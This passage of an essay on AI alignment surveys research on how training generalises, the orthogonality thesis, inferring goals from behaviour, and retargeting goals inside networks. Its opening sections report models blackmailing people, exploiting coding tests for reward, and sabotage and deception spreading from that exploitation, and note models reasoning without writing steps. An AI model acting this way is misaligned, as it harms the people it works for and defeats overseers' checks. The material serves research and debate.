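The second and third rows reward the same actions. To get the better answers, the researchers added instructions about honesty, openness or deference to people when the model wrote its answers, then removed them before training. This is close to recontextualization. They also mention an even closer variant, in which putting an instruction to be ruthless in front of well-behaved answers during training reduced misbehaviour more.

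The last row used the advice data, which looked least like the tests. In that data, a person has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, whereas in the tests the AI has the dilemma and can act. The quality of the explanations accounted for most of the difference. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

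Low scores on the three tests did not always mean better behaviour elsewhere. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did best overall on an earlier version of Anthropic's audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

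The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs before teaching it to chat. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though few of the stories involved blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. When they made the training more varied by adding descriptions of tools to chat tasks that didn't need any, the model improved faster on the three tests. *Model Spec Midtraining*, which Anthropic also published in May 2026, likewise teaches a model its specification before alignment training, to change how that training generalises.

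These effects are large, but they concern only some kinds of failure. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its reward when the reward encourages this. They also worked mostly with small and medium-sized models. They use "reasoning" to mean the explanations a model gives to users, not its private reasoning before it answers.

A later assessment from the same company is less hopeful. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, now also investigates incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and systems. The team also worries that more of a model's thinking is missing from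 its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. If that trend continues, designers will find it harder to check whether a model that has learned to give good reasons also acts on them.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. But each method targeted one failure that researchers already knew how to measure. A method that also reduces sycophancy on a new test has generalised, but not as far as designers need if they want good character in situations they haven't imagined.

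Lindsey's statement is an overall judgement from a team that works closely with the newest models, while Kutasov and colleagues ran controlled comparisons on older ones. The two are compatible. Training on some data generalizes much more widely than training on other data, and designers can't yet reliably identify the data that generalize widely.

### Did the split fail, or only its conditions?

A defender of the split can reply that these cases don't refute davidad's argument. The argument requires that all near-best policies for the objective be safe, and that training find one of them. The CoinRun agent scored badly when the coin moved, so training had not found a near-best policy for an objective that covers all levels. Anthropic's coding tests gave full marks for exploits, so the objective was wrong. The argument doesn't apply to either case, because at least one of its conditions failed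 in each.

The reply is correct but incomplete. Some of the experiments support it, because inoculation prompting and recontextualization change how a model trains, and both reduced the harm from a faulty reward without fixing it. A training team can therefore sometimes limit the harm from mistakes made by the team that wrote the goal.

However, the reply defends only the claim that two correct halves make a correct whole. Laboratories also need a small error in one half to do only limited harm, and the evidence on this is unfavorable. In Anthropic's study, the error was in some coding tests, but the harm included sabotage and deception on tasks that didn't involve those tests. Nobody could have estimated that harm from the reward the model wrongly received for exploiting the tests.

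The remedies also required more information than the reward contains. Whoever writes an instruction permitting or discouraging an exploit has to know that the reward differs from the intended goal, and roughly how. A training team given only the reward function would have had no reason to write either instruction.

The defender could answer by counting the instructions, the sample answers and the reasons in them as part of the specification. Anthropic's two training runs then had different specifications, which would explain why they produced different agents. But on this definition, the people who write the specification can't finish it before training starts. Kutasov and colleagues found their best data by training models on many versions and measuring how each one behaved. A team working this way has to train the agent to find out what its specification means, and Kutasov and colleagues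 warn that other companies' models may respond differently to the same methods.

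## Whether an agent has a goal that can be separated from the rest of it

A team can specify, inspect or replace an agent's goal on its own only if the agent has a goal distinct from its beliefs and methods. Even a well-designed agent may not have one. Suppose a thermostat with an exact thermometer corrects half of any departure from the target temperature each hour. This is the best rule if heat is expensive (r = 2) and the house holds its temperature, and also if heat is cheaper (r = 1) and 15 per cent of any departure fades by itself each hour. The engineer calculated the fraction from a price and a model of the house, but the machine stores only the fraction and not the price or the model, so nobody could recover the price without knowing what the engineer believed about the house.

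### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument that goals are independent of the rest of an agent in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, even counting grains of sand. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to become unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

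The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might still be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. Even if every combination of goal and intelligence is possible, each one might have to be built from scratch.

Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. The weak form says that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong form adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond computing how to achieve its goal. If aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, so planning for paperclips does not seem to require valuing them for their own sake. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that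 if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with any goal. But the builders might need to know the goal from the start.

Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* takes the strong form of the orthogonality thesis to mean that the shortest program for an agent is about as long as a program for its intelligence plus a program for its goal. Taylor rejects this. She thinks agents' values tend to change as they become more intelligent, but she also rejects the opposite view, that all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same goal. She doubts, too, that agents divide neatly into beliefs, which change on reflection, and values, which don't.

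One of her arguments is that some goals fit some minds much better than others, because a goal that takes ten thousand lines of code to write from scratch may take one line in an agent that already has the right concepts. Another uses logical induction, a theoretical method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The probabilities of statements that can never be settled might look like values, which no evidence can correct, but they also shift over time to become consistent with the other probabilities, and it is hard to know in advance which statements can never be settled.

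For designers, Taylor's most serious argument is that intelligent agents replace their concepts as they learn. A goal stated in the old concepts may have no clear meaning in the new ones, and she finds the known ways of translating it unsatisfactory.

Taylor offers these as intuitive considerations, not proofs. The researcher Wei Dai replied that unless superintelligent agents all end up with the same values, alignment matters as much as ever. That is right, and it is compatible with Taylor's view. If she is correct, though, designers can't fix a goal first, add intelligence later and assume the goal will still mean the same thing.

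### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even if an agent has a goal, watching the agent is not enough to find out what it is. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, p(R).

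For example, somebody in a cold room can switch the heater on or leave it off, and always switches it on. At least three pairs explain this:

| Reward for "on" | Reward for "off" | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Chooses the action with the highest reward |
| −1 | 1 | Chooses the action with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Switches the heater on, whatever the rewards |

The first person likes warmth and is rational. The second hates warmth and always acts against their own interests. The third has a habit but no preference.

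A robot that wants to help should switch the heater on for the first person and off for the second. If it can't rule out either, its safest choice is to toss a coin. Its average reward is 0 where 1 was possible, so its regret is 1 in both cases, half of the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem of this kind. Without assumptions about the planner, every policy the robot could follow has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function.

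More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. *Occam's razor* shows that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when theories fit the data equally well, fails too. The complexity of an explanation here is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any pair that fits the behaviour, applying p to R gives the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a few more lines to produce the policy. Conversely, a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to produce a habit with zero reward. The habit is therefore always among the simplest explanations. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so R and −R are about equally simple.

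The proof requires a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation people would accept is more complex than the empty ones. It would have to state how strong every bias is and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This claim is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of an acceptable explanation.

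*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two physical theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. This is not true of preferences that a robot will act on, even if they predict the same behaviour.

People do often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, such as what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The models of human choice used in assistance games are assumptions of this kind. Anyone who tests an agent also needs such assumptions to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill.

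### Beliefs and values that trade places

Those examples are difficult partly because the planner could be anything. But even a perfectly consistent agent's preferences may not reveal its goal. Taylor notes that a change in an agent's values can offset a change in its beliefs. If the agent thinks certain situations are twice as likely but cares half as much about what happens in them, it makes the same choices.

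A theory of decision by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker makes this exact. An agent has preferences between events, such as "I go for a swim" and "I go for a swim and get cramp". Each event A has a probability P(A) and a value V(A), and the value of "A or B", when both can't happen, is the average of their values weighted by their probabilities. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the rule for when two descriptions represent the same preferences. If we set the average value of everything that might happen to 0, the second description must be

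P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + c·V(A))

V′(A) = a·V(A) / (1 + c·V(A))

where a is positive and c is any number that keeps every probability positive. With a = 1, the product of probability and value doesn't change, so whatever the formula adds to one it takes from the other. V′ is higher whenever V is, so the agent ranks all events in the same order.

Suppose a woman is equally likely to eat at her usual restaurant or at a new one, which may be good or bad. In the second description, a = 1 and c = −0.5.

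| Event | Probability, first description | Value, first description | Probability, second description | Value, second description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New restaurant, good meal | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 1.33 |
| New restaurant, bad meal | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Usual restaurant | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.105 |

In the first description, she thinks the new restaurant is as likely to be good as bad, and its average value is −0.1. In the second, she is more pessimistic but would enjoy a good meal more, and the average is −0.095. She prefers her usual restaurant in both.

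Suppose one team infers her values and happens to arrive at the second description. Another team works out from reviews that the new restaurant has an even chance of being good. Combining those values with that probability gives the new restaurant a value of (1.33 − 0.67)/2 = 0.33, so the assistant sends her there, although she prefers the usual one under either description. The values and the probability each come from an acceptable description of her, but they come from different descriptions and shouldn't be combined.

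Other decision theories avoid this by also using her preferences about gambles, such as a meal whose quality depends on a fair coin. Under the first description, she prefers her usual restaurant to that gamble, and under the second she prefers the gamble. Jeffrey thought it an advantage of his theory that it needs no such gambles, because many of them are impossible. For instance, a coin can't decide tomorrow's weather. Broome notes that even in Jeffrey's theory, an agent's preferences determine its probabilities if its values have no upper or lower limit, because c must then be zero.

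Under the second description, the new restaurant has a 29 per cent chance of being good if the woman goes there and a 50 per cent chance if she doesn't, so her choice is evidence about the food. Demski gives a similar example in *Probability is real and value is complex*, with a traveller choosing between two roads, and accepts this as a counterintuitive result of the axioms. A commenter suggested requiring that the choice carry no information about where the roads lead. This requirement is sensible and would rule out the second description of the woman, but it is a further assumption about the agent's beliefs that can't be derived from its preferences alone.

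### A goal stated in somebody's model of the world

A household that asks for a room at 20 degrees assumes the room has one temperature. Suppose a new thermostat has a much better model, in which the air is 17 degrees near the floor and 23 near the ceiling. The request could now mean the room's average temperature, the temperature at the thermometer, or the temperature where people sit. The household never chose between these because they were the same in its own model.

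Wentworth calls the general difficulty the pointers problem. People's values depend on things they infer from what they see and hear, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth points out that people want these things to be a certain way, not just to look that way. They may care about the happiness of somebody they will never meet, even if none of their choices would show it. Yet the things they care about are parts of their own model of the world, and some may not exist. It is unclear, for example, how an AI could help somebody who wants ghosts to be happy.

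Asking people for their judgements doesn't avoid the problem. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person marks down worlds in which mass graves appear in the news, but doesn't notice unreported killings. The AI concludes that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

An AI could adopt the person's model of the world, but then it would make the person's mistakes. If it uses its own better model, that model may not contain the things the goal refers to. The goal therefore has to be translated into the AI's model, and the translation may need revising whenever the AI learns new concepts. davidad's J needs such a translation too.

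Wentworth thinks at least some concepts will carry over. Even an alien studying Earth would probably group trees together, because examining one tree helps predict others. Nobody has shown that the same holds for concepts such as harm or a person's intentions.

### Machines built around a separate goal

Designers can try to avoid these difficulties by building an agent whose goal is in a part they can identify. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an agent made of separate modules. A world model predicts the results of a sequence of actions, a cost module scores those results, and an actor looks for the sequence with the lowest cost. Designers set one part of the cost module, and learning can't change that part. The other part, the critic, learns to predict the costs that the first part will assign later.

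If people's wishes change, engineers can replace the fixed cost and keep the world model, just as a rise in fuel prices changes the thermostat's controller but not its filter. But they have to retrain the critic, because it learned to predict the old cost. The cost module also has to read the world model's description of each predicted state. If the seventh number in that description stands for temperature, and retraining the world model makes it stand for humidity, an agent told to keep the seventh number near 20 will start controlling humidity. The actor's search will also favour plans that the critic or the world model overrates.

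In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals in the world. It would form theories that explain its data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it to check another AI's proposed actions and block any whose probability of causing harm exceeded a limit.

This is close to what belief-state sufficiency allows, because engineers can build the predictor without knowing how bad the harm would be. Suppose an action brings a benefit of 1 and risks a harm of 100. The limit should then be 1 per cent. If the harm were 200 instead, only the limit would need to change, to 0.5 per cent.

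The goal still affects the predictor in other ways. "Harm" is a human concept that needs translating into the predictor's terms. No predictor has enough computing power to be accurate about everything, so its designers need to know which questions matter. Its answers also have effects. If people believe its forecast of a bank run, they may withdraw their money and cause one. Taylor lists question-answering AIs that make their own predictions true among several cases where a simple way of dividing up an agent failed. Bengio and colleagues want to train the predictor so that it gains nothing from such effects, but people who act on its forecasts can still cause them.

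LeCun and Bengio would build the separation in from the start. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, hopes to find it in networks trained in the ordinary way. Researchers would look inside the network for its concept of the intended target, such as what the user wants, and for the process that searches for plans. They would then change the search so that it aims at that concept.

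If this worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because designers would set the network's objective directly. They would still have to choose the right target, and would probably have to repeat the edit throughout training. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. The method assumes that the network has a usable concept of the target and a search process that accepts new targets. *The pointer resolution problem* warns that even if the concept exists, it could be very fuzzy.

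Commenters mostly doubted the second assumption, because a good search relies on shortcuts that may work for only one goal. Suppose a program has to find its way through a maze of 10,000 squares. It can use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide to which squares to try first, and this works for any exit. A table of exact distances to one exit has 10,000 entries and makes searching unnecessary, but it is useless if the exit moves. Tables for every possible exit would need 100 million entries. A network trained with a single exit, under pressure to be efficient, may well learn only the table for that exit. One commenter similarly argued that if the chess program Stockfish were given the goal of keeping as many pawns as possible, its knowledge of which moves win games would be no help.

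Wentworth replied that many shortcuts, such as straight-line distance, depend more on the environment than on the goal. He added that people take on new goals all the time, giving the example of a man whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The commenter granted that people can do many kinds of tasks, but pointed out that they are much better at some than others. A retargeted AI might pursue its new goal sincerely but far less competently than the old one.

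### What researchers have found inside trained networks

Some networks make plans that researchers can read and edit. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent's designers had given it no model of the game and no planning procedure. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict which way, if any, the agent would next push a box off each square. These probes did far better than ones that saw only the board, so the network had computed much of what it was going to do.

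The plans changed as the network computed. In one case it first planned a short route for a box, then switched to a longer one because the short route was blocked. Bush and colleagues could edit the plans to steer the agent into carrying out different ones. But the plans were means to the agent's goal of getting boxes onto targets, which stayed the same throughout.

*Searching for Goals* reports a direct attempt at Wentworth's proposal, on a network of about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a game of survival, crafting and fighting. Probes for the goals the agent might be pursuing did no better than probes given only the state of the game, and edits based on them didn't redirect the agent. It worked better to train copies of the agent on new rewards, such as points only for killing cows, and then transplant the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500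 and 50,000 weights, at most 1 per cent of the total, made the original agent as good at the new goal as the retrained copy.

This is weaker support for retargeting than it sounds, because the experimenter had to train an agent for each new goal before there was anything to transplant. The weights also seemed tied to particular goals the agent had already learned something about, and there seemed to be no common place to write an arbitrary goal. The post's interpretation is that the agent has adjustable reflexes and no long-range planning that could serve a new goal. In 2023 Mini and colleagues had changed a maze-solving agent's behaviour by editing an internal feature, but that feature was imperfectly correlated with the real goal.

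Language models may be easier to retarget, since a prompt can already give them a wide range of goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the model GPT-OSS-20B by giving it a text map of a grid and asking it to walk to a goal square. Probes could decode several planned moves from the network's activity, as well as a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. After the model had written out its reasoning, its activity contained less about the layout and more about the next move.

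The decoded position of the goal is a belief about where the square is. We can't learn from it what makes the model walk there, and the model's behaviour suggests that the prompt was not the only influence. In a maze with a key that opened nothing, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. In another maze, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without it. Changing only the decoded position of the goal would leave this attraction to keys in place.

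Small changes to a large model's weights can alter its aims broadly, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed. But those changes came from training, and they had effects that nobody had specified. To retarget a model, people would have to identify the right change themselves and know what else it would affect.
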